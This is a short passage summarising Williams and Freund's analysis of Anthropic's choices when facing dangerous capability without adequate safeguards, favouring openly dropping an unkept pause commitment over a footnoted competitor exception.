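Williams and Freund consider what Anthropic could have done if it had reached a dangerous level of capability without adequate safeguards. It could have kept its commitment, paused and fallen behind. It could have gone ahead by using its exception for cases where competitors were careless. The third option was to drop the commitment and explain why, as it did in February 2026. They prefer the third option because they think being honest about constraints is better than leaving in place a promise that the company won't follow in practice. Using the exception would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that its own models added little risk, even if they added a lot.

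The exception was also in a footnote, and many readers thought the pause commitment was unconditional. Some of them lost trust in Anthropic when it dropped the commitment. Any competitor that read the policy the same way would have had no reason to fear that Anthropic would match a cut in safeguards.
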